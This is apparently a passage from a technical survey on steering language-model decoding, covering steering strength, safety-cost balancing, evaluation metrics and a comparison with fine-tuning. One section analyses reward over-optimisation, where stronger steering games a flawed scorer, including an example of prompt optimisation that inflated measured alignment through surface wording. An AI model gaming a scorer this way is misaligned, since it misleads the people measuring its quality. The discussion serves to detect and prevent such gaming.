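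### Choosing the steering strength

The steering strength γ is the exponent of R in p(v | h) R(hv)^γ. With R = 0.1 after *a* and 0.6 after *b*, the first token's probabilities are:

| γ | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Only γ = 1 gives the target distribution. If R is exact, γ = 1 already blocks every dead end, so a higher value moves the output farther from the base model without improving compliance. Using γ = 2 for the first token raises the divergence from 1.61 nats to 1.84, even if the rest of the text follows the target exactly.

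Other values of γ can help when the scorer's errors are systematic. If it outputs 0.32 and 0.77, the square roots of the correct values, γ = 2 restores the right probabilities. An overconfident scorer needs an exponent below 1. Changing the exponent cannot fix a scorer that ranks the tokens in the wrong order.

The best strength therefore has to be found by experiment. To control sentiment, Liu and colleagues tried values of α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 prompts for which GPT-2 Large wrote positive and negative continuations equally often. They chose 3.2 because above that value, further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in control. On the full set of such prompts, this setting raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94% and perplexity from 29 to 46. The tuning prompts apparently came from the same set as the test prompts, which can make the results look slightly too good.

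A developer should choose the steering strength on a separate set of prompts. A few hundred are enough to compare strengths of, say, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, with the outputs judged by a classifier that was not used to train the scorer. The smallest strength that meets the requirement is usually the best choice. The decoder can also record ln q(v | h) − ln p(v | h) for each token it samples. Summing these values over each text and averaging the sums over many texts estimates KL(q‖p) with almost no extra computation.

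TRACE instead multiplies the log-odds of success by an adjustable factor. A factor of 2 squares the odds, which changes R from 0.1 to 0.012, or from 0.6 to 0.69. Unlike an exponent, this multiplier has less effect once success is likely. For two tokens with R = 0.90 and 0.99, an exponent of γ = 2 weights the second 1.21 times as heavily as the first, but doubling the log-odds weights it only 1.01 times as heavily.

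As Weng and colleagues raised the multiplier from 1 to 1.8, toxicity fell and perplexity rose. Their main results for GPT-2 Large show how quickly the returns diminish:

| System | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| TRACE with a decoding multiplier | 1.6% | 29.8 |

The multiplier cost more perplexity than all the steering before it, for one percentage point. (Liu and colleagues measured 52% for the same unsteered model. The online toxicity classifier has presumably changed since, so these figures are comparable only with each other.)

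Even the middle row involves strong steering. Before fitting the token weights, Weng and colleagues multiplied the classifier's log-odds by 10 and added 3. This lowers a 20% probability that a text is non-toxic to about 1 in 52,000.

Each attribute can have its own strength. When Weng and colleagues asked for text that was both political and non-toxic, they applied the multiplier only to the political score. The average political score rose from 0.34 to 0.52 and toxicity did not increase, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.8.

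A developer can fix the permitted divergence instead of the strength. He et al. let the output diverge from the openly licensed model by a set number of nats per token and solve for the mixing weight at every step. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so the total stays within the overall limit. The same method could limit attribute steering. In the two-token example, γ = 1 gives a divergence of 0.38 nats at the first token, and a cap of 0.1 would reduce γ to about 0.54.

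### Balancing a reward against a safety cost

When one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm, the developer also has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Chittepu and colleagues use the score r − λc, where λ sets the balance between the reward r and the cost c. Their method, LARA, treats λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of cost.

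To find the λ that meets a given limit on the average cost, the developer samples several replies to each calibration prompt from the base model and scores them once. Weighting these replies by exp((r − λc)/β) estimates the average cost after steering for any λ. This average never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ where it reaches the limit, without generating new text.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a harmful reply with reward 1 and cost 1 or a safe reply with reward 0.5 and cost 0, and β is 0.5. With λ = 0, steering raises the probability of the harmful reply from 50% to 73%. If the limit is 30%, λ has to be 0.92.

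For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues describe the method as exact for best-of-N but only a heuristic for token-level steering. Best-of-N in fact only approximates the exponential weights in the calculation, but in their tests the chosen λ put it at the cost limit. One pair of evaluation models scored the replies from all the token-level methods as safer but less helpful than the unsteered model's. A developer who steers token by token should therefore measure the cost of the steered output and adjust λ. The limit applies only to the average cost, so rare but serious harm can remain.

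### What steering costs at inference time

The extra time depends mainly on how often the auxiliary model runs. For a text of 100 tokens, FUDGE's classifier needs 20,000 evaluations, one for each of 200 candidates at every step, while NADO's scorer needs only 100 because it scores the whole vocabulary at once. The decoder can evaluate candidates in parallel and reuse the cached prefix, so FUDGE is not 200 times slower, but it still needs much more computing power.

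If one pass of the auxiliary model scores the whole vocabulary, parameter counts give a rough estimate of how much it adds to decoding time. For GeDi, which runs its small model twice per token, the estimated increase is about 46%, and Krause and colleagues measured 58%. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model running alongside a 70-billion-parameter one, the estimate is under 3%, and He and colleagues measured about 10%.

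The table gives published inference times relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Relative time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 1.1 | Weng and colleagues |
| NADO | At most 2 | Meng and colleagues' stated ceiling |
| GeDi and DExperts | 2–3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Mix and Match | 7.5 | Mireshghallah and colleagues |
| MuCoLa | 15–20 | Kumar and colleagues |
| PPLM | 40 | Liu and colleagues |

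Weng and colleagues compiled all these figures except NADO's. Several come from earlier papers that used different hardware, so small differences mean little. Krause and colleagues measured 1.6 for GeDi and about 50 for PPLM. TRACE's figure is for generating one text at a time, and the ratio may differ on a server that handles many requests together. Hardware can't explain the large gap between methods that add a pass or two per token and those that repeatedly revise the text or the model's activations.

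### Steering only some of the tokens

The decoder can save time by running the scorer only when the base model's next-token distribution is uncertain. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this uncertainty by the distribution's entropy, −Σ p ln p. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one among three has 1.10. Across models and tasks, the best threshold was about 1.0.

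Forward consistency explains why this can work. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.99, R after that token can be at most about 1% higher than before it, so steering can hardly make the token more likely. But steering might still need to make the token much less likely. If R is 0.01 after this token and 1 after every other, exact steering would cut its probability from 99% to about 50%. An entropy gate would skip such tokens, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that low-entropy tokens can have large effects later. In the two-token example, the first choice has an entropy of only 0.50, so a threshold of 1.0 would skip it.

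Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Llama-3 models on harmful requests, general instructions and questions that invite false answers. Scores usually peaked when the decoder steered 20–80% of tokens. Steering about 20% generally matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Steering only the opening tokens was competitive on harmful requests but not on general instructions. When the decoder steered every token, increasing the steering strength sometimes made the output much worse, whereas sparse steering tolerated higher strengths.

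Steering every token would be optimal if the soft values were exact, so the decline probably comes from errors in the scorer. Its training loss requires only that the average score over a text's prefixes match the final reward, which leaves the individual scores undetermined. With a better scorer, steering more often might help. The reward model that judged the output is from the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training rewards, but a check with GPT-4o on some settings showed similar trends.

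CoGate's gate depends on the expert's confidence instead. To choose a threshold, *CoGate* took partial programs, continued them with and without the expert's token, and compared how often the finished programs both worked and were secure. The expert helped most with a threshold of about 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.1 its tokens made the results worse overall, and above 0.9 it rarely intervened. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the share of tasks solved securely within ten attempts was 41.0% without steering, 44.2% with the ungated CoSec+ and 56.8% with CoGate.

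The 56.8% comes from measuring confidence by normalised entropy, which is 1 minus the entropy divided by its maximum. Using the expert's highest token probability instead gave 49.4%. A highest probability of 0.6 means one token is the clear favourite, but if the calculation covers a vocabulary of 50,000, a normalised confidence of 0.6 means the entropy is the same as for about 76 equally likely tokens.

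CoGate still runs the expert at every step, so it improves quality but doesn't save time. An entropy gate on the base model saves time. A developer could use both gates and steer only when the base model has high entropy and the expert has high confidence.

### Correcting the distribution with several partial texts

Token-by-token steering distorts the distribution over whole texts unless the scorer is exact. Suppose that texts are two tokens long and that the base model starts with *a* 80% of the time and with *b* 20% of the time. The allowed second tokens have a total probability of 0.1 after *a* and 0.6 after *b*. Weighting each first token by that probability gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for *a* and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for *b*, which normalize to target shares of 40% and 60%. A decoder that only blocks forbidden tokens still starts with *a* 80% of the time.

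Sequential Monte Carlo applies such weights while the texts are still growing:

1. Start several copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend every copy by one token with the steered decoder and update its weight.
3. When the weights become uneven, draw a new set of partial texts in proportion to them, then make the weights equal again.
4. Continue until the texts are complete, and select one in proportion to its weight.

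With ten copies, about eight start with *a* and two with *b*. After the second token, the two groups have total weights of 0.8 and 1.2, so resampling leaves about four copies that start with *a* and six that start with *b*.

The method also corrects for errors in a learned scorer. With γ = 1 and no truncation, the weight at prefix h is multiplied by m/R_θ(h), where m is the average estimate one token later, as in NADO's consistency penalty. In the earlier example, a scorer that doubled the estimate for *a* made the decoder start with *a* 57% of the time. At the next step, the factor after *a* is 0.1/0.2, which halves the weight of those texts and brings their share back to 40%. The weight of a finished text is multiplied by a final factor of C(y)/R_θ(y), so failures have a weight of 0.

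The result is exact only as the number of copies goes to infinity, and every copy needs its own base-model computation. Resampling can't help with problems that become visible only at the end. The decoder also can't display words as it writes them, because it may later discard them.

For rules that a program checks, finding the total allowed probability can mean testing more than 100,000 tokens at each step. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid this. Their decoder draws a token, checks it, removes it if it fails and draws again until one passes. That token is an exact sample from the allowed ones. The decoder then continues until a second draw passes, only to estimate the allowed probability. If n tokens failed in total and those before the first success had a combined probability of ψ,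 the estimate is

(1 − ψ)/(n + 1)

Suppose one forbidden token has probability 0.5 and the rest are allowed. The estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 another quarter of the time, and 0.25 the remaining half. Its average is 0.5, the correct value, and sequential Monte Carlo only requires estimates to be correct on average.

The decoder typically checked two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, generation took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.9 seconds when the decoder checked the whole vocabulary. The table shows accuracy and seconds per example for Llama 3.1 8B models. The last column shows results with sequential Monte Carlo added, using five copies.

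| Task | Unsteered | Blocking tokens | Blocking and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% / 0.8 | 56.9% / 1.1 | 60.8% / 5.3 |
| JSON documents | 68.3% / 2.4 | 78.1% / 3.8 | 90.3% / 10.5 |
| Planning goals | 3.2% / 1.1 | 18.0% / 0.8 | 52.8% / 2.6 |
| Text patterns | 57.0% / 0.1 | 99.3% / 0.1 | 99.0% / 0.4 |

Resampling helped most with planning goals, where a prefix can pass the check and still be impossible to complete. It did not help with text patterns, because their checker rejects a prefix as soon as no valid ending exists. For database queries, drawing ten complete texts and discarding the invalid ones reached 60.0% in 2.8 seconds, so the more elaborate method was hardly worth using.

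A formality requirement doesn't strictly forbid any token, so the rejection step never rejects one. A developer who wants formal translations can still run sequential Monte Carlo with a learned scorer. To test first whether resampling would help, the developer can record m/R_θ(h) during ordinary steered decoding, which takes little extra compute. If the product of these factors hardly varies from text to text, resampling will change little.

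## Measuring control and text quality

Judging a steered model takes five measurements of the same outputs: attribute success, fluency, diversity, fidelity to the task and distance from the base model. The first two can miss obvious failures. For example, a decoder that answers every request with "We thank you for your enquiry" passes every formality check, and its perplexity is unremarkable because the sentence is fluent. Counting the different sentences it produces would expose the problem, and so would checking whether the reply answers the request.

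Papers often don't measure fidelity when the task is to continue a prompt, since almost any continuation is acceptable. Fidelity matters a great deal for translation and rewriting. In an early trial of DExperts as a rewriting tool, Liu and colleagues turned "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" into "A very nice restaurant". The output is positive and fluent but omits the complaint about the staff.

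Distance from the base model is easiest to interpret next to the smallest distance that could give the same success rate. For a prompt with R = 0.2, reaching 80% compliance takes at least 0.83 nats. If a decoder reaches 80% at 2 nats, the other 1.17 nats are its divergence from the distribution closest to the base model with that success rate, and they add no compliance.

### Fluency and diversity

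Perplexity is low when text is predictable, and a repeat of a sentence the model has just written is very predictable. Suppose a text opens with a 20-token sentence at a perplexity of 30, then repeats it four times at a perplexity of 1.1. The perplexity of the whole text is 2.1. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found surprisingly low perplexity in generated text that was stuck in a loop. *RangeSWA* (2026) therefore interprets perplexity alongside two other measures, the entropy of the words used and the frequency of repeated four-word sequences.

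Blandness is harder to detect. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote deliberately repetitive, incoherent and bland answers to twenty questions. Perplexity distinguished only some of these types of answer from normal ones.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations. A large language model rated the fluency of the outputs. The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its length, tracked these ratings more closely than perplexity did. When activation steering successfully introduced a topic, fluency fell sharply, partly because the texts repeated themselves. The study doesn't cover decoding with an auxiliary model, but similar damage can occur there. When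 Liu and colleagues used only an anti-expert against toxicity, distinct-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

A high average perplexity can also mislead. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 142 for PPLM's positive continuations, compared with 29 for unsteered GPT-2, and traced the difference to occasional texts with extreme values. For example, nine texts with a perplexity of 20 and one with 20,000 average 2,018. Averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives 40. Reporting the median as well would show whether most texts got worse or only a few.

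Diversity scores depend on the amount of text measured. Distinct-n falls as texts get longer or more numerous because common words recur, so a comparison needs equal amounts of text from each system. It also needs to measure diversity across outputs, because the decoder that produces only one polite sentence has a perfect type-token ratio within each output, since no word in that sentence repeats.

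Some loss of diversity is unavoidable, since formal sentences are a subset of all sentences. The fair comparison is with base-model texts that passed the oracle, if collecting them by rejection sampling is practical. These texts show how varied and fluent perfectly steered output would be.

### Word overlap and coverage

BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, so a translation can score high even if a small change reverses its meaning. If the reference is "The meeting has been cancelled until further notice", the translation "The meeting has not been cancelled until further notice" gets a BLEU of 60 out of 100. The paraphrase "We have called off the meeting for now" gets 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

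BLEU can also partly measure the controlled attribute. In formal translation, deleting "uh" moves the output closer to a fluent reference and also raises the formality score, so a gain on both measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone has to compare the translation with its source to catch missing or invented content.

Coverage measures only whether the required words appear, so NADO's output "create a pottery wheel in the garden" counts as a complete success. Some papers also report the share of texts with at least one required word, which can be far higher than the share with all of them.

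### When the oracle is also the judge

Suppose a formality oracle accepts 95% of formal sentences and mistakenly accepts 2% of informal ones. If the base model writes formally 20% of the time, 92% of the accepted sentences are formal. If it writes formally only 1% of the time, 32% of them are. A decoder that sampled perfectly from q* would score 100% with this oracle in both cases, so the training oracle's score is a less reliable measure of control when the attribute is rarer.

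Measuring control with a separate classifier helps only if that classifier makes different mistakes from the model that steers the text. Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment experts in their system, DExperts, on a set of film reviews, then measured success with a classifier trained on the same set. They had also used that classifier to select the prompts. Their human comparison is better evidence. Raters judged DExperts better at continuing positive prompts negatively than each of four of the other systems in 62–78% of comparisons.

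The same problem can arise with online scoring services, which Weng and colleagues note can serve as the oracle for fitting TRACE's token weights. If a developer then reports scores from the same service, those scores partly measure how well the weights fit that service.

Some mistakes shared by the scorer and the classifier used for evaluation are harmful. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities. A scorer trained on such a classifier can lower the measured toxicity by avoiding these mentions. Counting the mentions before and after steering is an easy way to check for this.

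A language model can judge the outputs once its ratings have been compared with people's. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. They measured agreement with the model using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for whether the topic was present, 0.62 for fluency and only 0.46 for following the instruction. In nearly half of the disagreements on instructions, the model judge gave two points out of two and the researchers gave one. Most of these texts merely elaborated on the prompt, for example by defining the word "belief" when asked to explain a belief.

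### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Published success rates are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own prompts and classifier. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran 12 systems under shared conditions. They started with 380 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Of these, 110 presented a new model or control method, and 44 of those controlled sentiment, topic or keywords. Only 10 came with usable code and trained models. They dropped two because their topics did not match the others', then added two common baselines and two prompted chat models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

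The systems ran with their published settings on 7,231 prompts from four sets, using three random seeds. For sentiment, they had to produce one positive and one negative text from each prompt. The table gives the success rate in per cent according to each of three classifiers, followed by two measures of fluency. For the chat models, it shows only the zero-shot results (prompts without examples), which were better than those with two examples.

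| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 75 | 12.0 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 118 | 11.4 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 99 | 11.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 47 | 12.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 1,911 | 12.7 |
| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 30 | 12.9 |
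| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 17 | 13.2 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 129 | 10.7 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 65 | 11.9 |

Prior CTG and DisCup steer GPT-2 with learned prefixes. BOLT learns biases to add to the logits, and CAT-PAW varies the steering strength by position.

GeDi ranks as the best system or a middling one depending on the classifier. On human-written reviews, DeBERTa correctly classified only 73% of the positive ones, and its overall accuracy was 86%. If it made the same mistakes on generated text, a system that always hit the target sentiment would also score 86%, so GeDi's 81% is better than it looks. Other systems scored above 86%, perhaps because their text expresses sentiment more bluntly than the reviews do. The DeBERTa classifier also comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, so it isn't a neutral measure. Taking a majority vote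 of the three classifiers instead of the average moves GeDi from third place to first.

The DExperts score probably measures the unsteered base model, because the study's appendix lists the steering strength α as 0, which leaves the base model's logits unchanged. Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. An unsteered model has to score 50% in this design. If 70% of its continuations of a prompt are positive, it scores 70% when the target is positive and 30% when it is negative, which averages to 50%. The table has no row for plain GPT-2, which would have revealed the problem.

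This also affects the study's main conclusion, that most systems do worse than their original papers report. Of the eight scores Lorandi and Belz could compare, from six systems, five were lower than published, and the correlation between old and new scores was 0.31. Without DExperts, four of seven were lower and the correlation is 0.74. The remaining differences are still large. BOLT fell from 80% to 65% on sentiment, and Prior CTG from 99.7% to 91.6%, while CAT-PAW rose from 49% to 77% on topic. The median difference is 8 points, so a smaller published lead over a system tested elsewhere is weak evidence that a system is better.

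SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, is meant to correct perplexity's bias against rare words. For a sentence S it is

SLOR(S) = ( ln p(S) − ln pᵤ(S) ) / |S|

where |S| is the number of tokens and pᵤ(S) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without any context. Higher is better. Suppose two ten-token sentences differ in one word. In one, the word has a probability of 0.1 in context and 0.001 without it. In the other, a rare name has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001. Context makes both words 100 times more likely, so the sentences have the same SLOR, but the one with the name has twice the perplexity.

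Perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems very differently. Their correlation on sentiment, which should be negative because lower perplexity is better, was −0.07 across all systems and −0.98 without the chat models. Lorandi and Belz conclude that SLOR corrects perplexity's bias against unusual but fluent text. That may be right, but a few outputs with extremely high perplexity could also explain Falcon's average of 1,911. Such outputs would affect SLOR much less because it averages logarithms.

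The SLOR values look too high. If pᵤ were a token's actual frequency, the average SLOR over a body of text could not exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 for GPT-2 and 12.4 for BLOOM, the two models used to compute the scores. The study set pᵤ to the probability these models assign a token with no context, which may instead reflect how likely the token is to start a text.

SLOR does not detect repetition either. CTRL, a model trained to follow control codes, had the highest SLOR for topic control, 15.0, but its distinct-3 was 8.5%, compared with 59–89% for the other systems. Part of that gap comes from length, since CTRL generated up to 256 tokens and the others at most 100.

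For topic control, Prior CTG and GeDi reached 84%, while Llama 2 reached only 56%. All three classifiers used to judge topic were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles that GeDi's developers also used, so they may have scored on-topic text too low when it was written in another style. PPLM's 72% apparently covers only science and technology, the easiest topic for every system.

Keyword coverage scores depend heavily on how coverage is defined. BOLT included at least one required word in 99% of its texts and all four in 27%. For Llama 2, the figures were 90% and 28%. C BART, which inserts and replaces words until the required ones are present, included all four in every text, but its SLOR was only 9.7.

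Average accuracy hides a similar gap when a text needs two attributes. Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 86% of texts and the topic right in 65%, an average of 75%, but it got both right in only 54%.

Lorandi and Belz also measured generation time and memory use. For one sentiment text, PPLM took 37 seconds, BOLT 23, GeDi 2.8, Llama 2 1.9 and Prior CTG 0.35. Llama 2 needed 138 GB of memory, compared with 9.4 GB for GeDi and 6.6 GB for Prior CTG. The chat models ran on faster graphics cards and the systems wrote texts of different lengths, so only the large differences in time are informative.

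The study has no human ratings and tests each system at a single steering strength. It leaves out NADO, and its literature search ended in September 2023. Its conclusion that specialised systems beat general-purpose models rests on chat models from that year. Llama 2 came within two points of the best system on sentiment, so a current model would probably match or beat that system with a prompt alone.

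### How stronger steering exploits the scorer

At moderate strength, a steered decoder mostly finds texts that have the attribute, along with superficial cues such as capital letters and missing contractions. As the strength rises, fewer real improvements remain, and more of the gain in score comes from texts whose scores are too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this reward over-optimisation. The score keeps rising while the actual quality levels off and eventually falls.

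A small example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 60% of a base model's texts are informal and have both a score and a true quality of 0.2. Another 39.9% are properly formal, with 0.8 for both. The last 0.1% are pompous nonsense, which the scorer rates at 1.0 and readers at 0.1. Steering multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score and 1/β is the steering strength.

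| Strength 1/β | Share of nonsense | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The fault is easy to miss at the settings that work well. A developer who checks 50 texts at a strength of 10 has a 40% chance of seeing no nonsense.

Optimisation can also exploit surface features without producing nonsense. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), automatic changes to a prompt raised the measured alignment of a system's explanations from 23% to 80%. The gain came from imitating the expected wording, and the system became no more precise at finding defects. The sentiment experts in DExperts have a comparable weakness: on their own, they tend to write about every subject as if it were a film.

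Steering at each token can also favor implausible tokens that the scorer mistakenly rates highly, so DExperts removes unlikely tokens before reweighting. According to *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), choosing the token with the highest estimated advantage, with no other constraint, typically produces degenerate text.

Steering too strongly can hurt performance even when there is no flawed reward to exploit. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) steers a model away from a weaker version of its own predictions. With the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, a guidance strength of 0.8 lowered scores by 8 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and by 10 on HumanEval, a programming test. A strength of 1.0 lowered them by 20 and 22 points. The range of useful strengths was narrow on every generation task.

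Hsu and colleagues, whose best-of-N experiments showed accuracy falling at large N, explain the decline by analysing regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible choice of texts. One term in their bound describes how selection magnifies the scorer's errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scorer on the base model's texts. After steering from p to q, the average size of the error is at most

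ε √( Σ q(y)²/p(y) )

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For best-of-N with no tied scores, the square root equals N/√(2N − 1), which is 2.9 for N = 16, 5.7 for N = 64 and 22.6 for N = 1,024. For a hard constraint it is 1/√R, so if one text in a thousand has the attribute, the error can be magnified about 32 times.

Hsu and colleagues' bound is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple counterexample in which a scorer rates every text too high by the same amount. There ε is large, but the ranking is perfect and best-of-N does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy matters most among the highest-scoring texts, which an average over ordinary outputs barely measures. For instance, the scorer in the earlier example is exactly right on 99.9% of texts.

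How many texts score near the maximum also matters. Hsu and colleagues model the share of texts within a distance u of the top score as u^(1/κ), for scores between 0 and 1. With κ = 2, 10% of texts lie within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with 0.01% when κ = 0.5. In their analysis, selection should be gentle when many texts score near the maximum, because aggressive weights add more distortion than reward. When few texts do, aggressive selection is worth the risk. Best-of-Tails therefore makes its weights nearly linear when κ is large. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples.

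*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises an analysis of imperfect scorers in which true quality can peak and then decline, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The bound doesn't determine which of these applies, so the developer has to measure the curve.

### A minimal test protocol

A developer can run a useful test with a few hundred prompts that played no part in training or tuning.

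1. **Set the baselines.** Run the unsteered base model, the base model with the best prompt available, and best-of-N with the same scorer. Use the same sampling settings and length limits for all of them, and add texts from rejection sampling if the attribute is common enough.
2. **Use a held-out judge.** Choose a classifier with different training data from the oracle's, or a language model, and check it against human labels on a sample of steered texts. Report its score next to the oracle's. If the oracle's score rises with the strength and the held-out score doesn't, the decoder is exploiting the oracle.
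3. **Sweep the strength.** Start at 0, which has to reproduce the base model's results, and continue until quality clearly falls. At each setting, record all five measurements and read the texts with the highest oracle scores, where exploitation appears first.
4. **Compare blind.** Show people a steered and an unsteered text for the same input in random order, and ask separately which one has the attribute, which reads better and which does the task. With 100 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5.
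5. **Test unrelated tasks.** Leave the steering on and run a mathematics test, a programming test and some ordinary requests.

Comparing random pairs of texts is a weak test for rare faults. When Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with GPT-2 in this way, raters judged DExperts less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic. Yet DExperts had reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 52% to 13%. Most random pairs contain nothing toxic, so raters see little difference in toxicity. For rare faults, people should also review the texts that either judge flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to find faults that both judges missed.

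## Deciding between steering and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can aim at the same target distribution as steering. If both reached it, their outputs would be indistinguishable and the developer could choose on cost alone. In practice, both fall short in different ways, so the choice also depends on how close each one gets, who has access to the weights, and whether anyone will need to undo the change.

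### Fine-tuning towards the same target

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, fine-tuned GPT-2 towards q*, the base model's distribution restricted to accepted texts. Their method, an adaptive form of distributional policy gradients, repeats four steps:

1. Sample texts from a proposal distribution, which at first is the base model.
2. Give each text y the weight p(y)C(y) divided by its probability under the proposal.
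3. Train the new model to make each text more probable, in proportion to its weight.
4. Once the new model is closer to q* than the proposal is, use it as the next proposal.

In the first round, accepted texts have a weight of 1 and rejected texts a weight of 0, so the method amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the base model's accepted texts. Later proposals produce accepted texts more often, and the weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the base model.

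A translation model has a different success probability R for every source sentence. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) therefore estimates R from several samples per input and divides each sample's weight by that estimate. Otherwise, sentences that are easy to translate into formal language would dominate training. An input with no accepted samples contributes nothing to training, so rare attributes are a problem for this method too.

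Let π be the fine-tuned model. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖target), whereas distributional policy gradients minimise KL(target‖π). Both divergences are zero when π matches the target, but they penalise different errors. Suppose π fails in 10% of texts and otherwise matches q*. Then KL(q*‖π) is only −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, so distributional policy gradients gain little by removing the last failures. Suppose instead that π never fails but covers only half of q*, measured by probability. Then KL(π‖q*) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(q*‖π) is infinite. One would therefore expect distributional policy gradients to leave some failures and reinforcement learning to lose variety.

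Khalifa and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They tested 17 constraints, including single words that GPT-2 uses in 0.006% to 0.7% of its texts, topic word lists, and classifiers for sentiment and clickbait. After 30,000 training steps, the average share of accepted texts was below 100%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty got slightly more texts accepted, but the texts were less varied and training was less stable. When the constraint was "very positive" text, two sentences made up 80% of the 10,000 samples from the reinforcement learning model. With a yes/no reward, the ideal solution keeps the base model's relative probabilities among accepted texts, so training ended far from its objective.

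Distributional policy gradients are also noisy. When π has reached the target, p(y)C(y)/π(y) equals R for every text, but each sampled text still produces an update that raises its own probability. These updates cancel only on average. Korbak and colleagues subtract R from the ratio, which makes every update zero at the target and leaves the average update unchanged. This raised success rates and made training more stable with small batches.

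Fine-tuning can also target the share of outputs that have a given property. Khalifa and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women 7.4% of the time. They aimed for 50%, which means multiplying the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5. The trained model reached 36.7%. When they also required every biography to be about a scientist, the share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, but only 28.8% of the biographies were about women. A decoder with a good estimate of R could apply the same multiplier without retraining, using the soft-constraint rule given earlier.

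### The comparison on toxicity

Weng and colleagues compared TRACE, which steers using a hidden Markov model, to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse texts. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt from GPT-2 Large. Average maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts.

| System | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Source of the figures |
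|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 | Own run |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 | Own run |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 | Own run |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | Copied from a 2021 paper |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 | Copied from a 2022 paper |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 | Copied from a 2022 paper |

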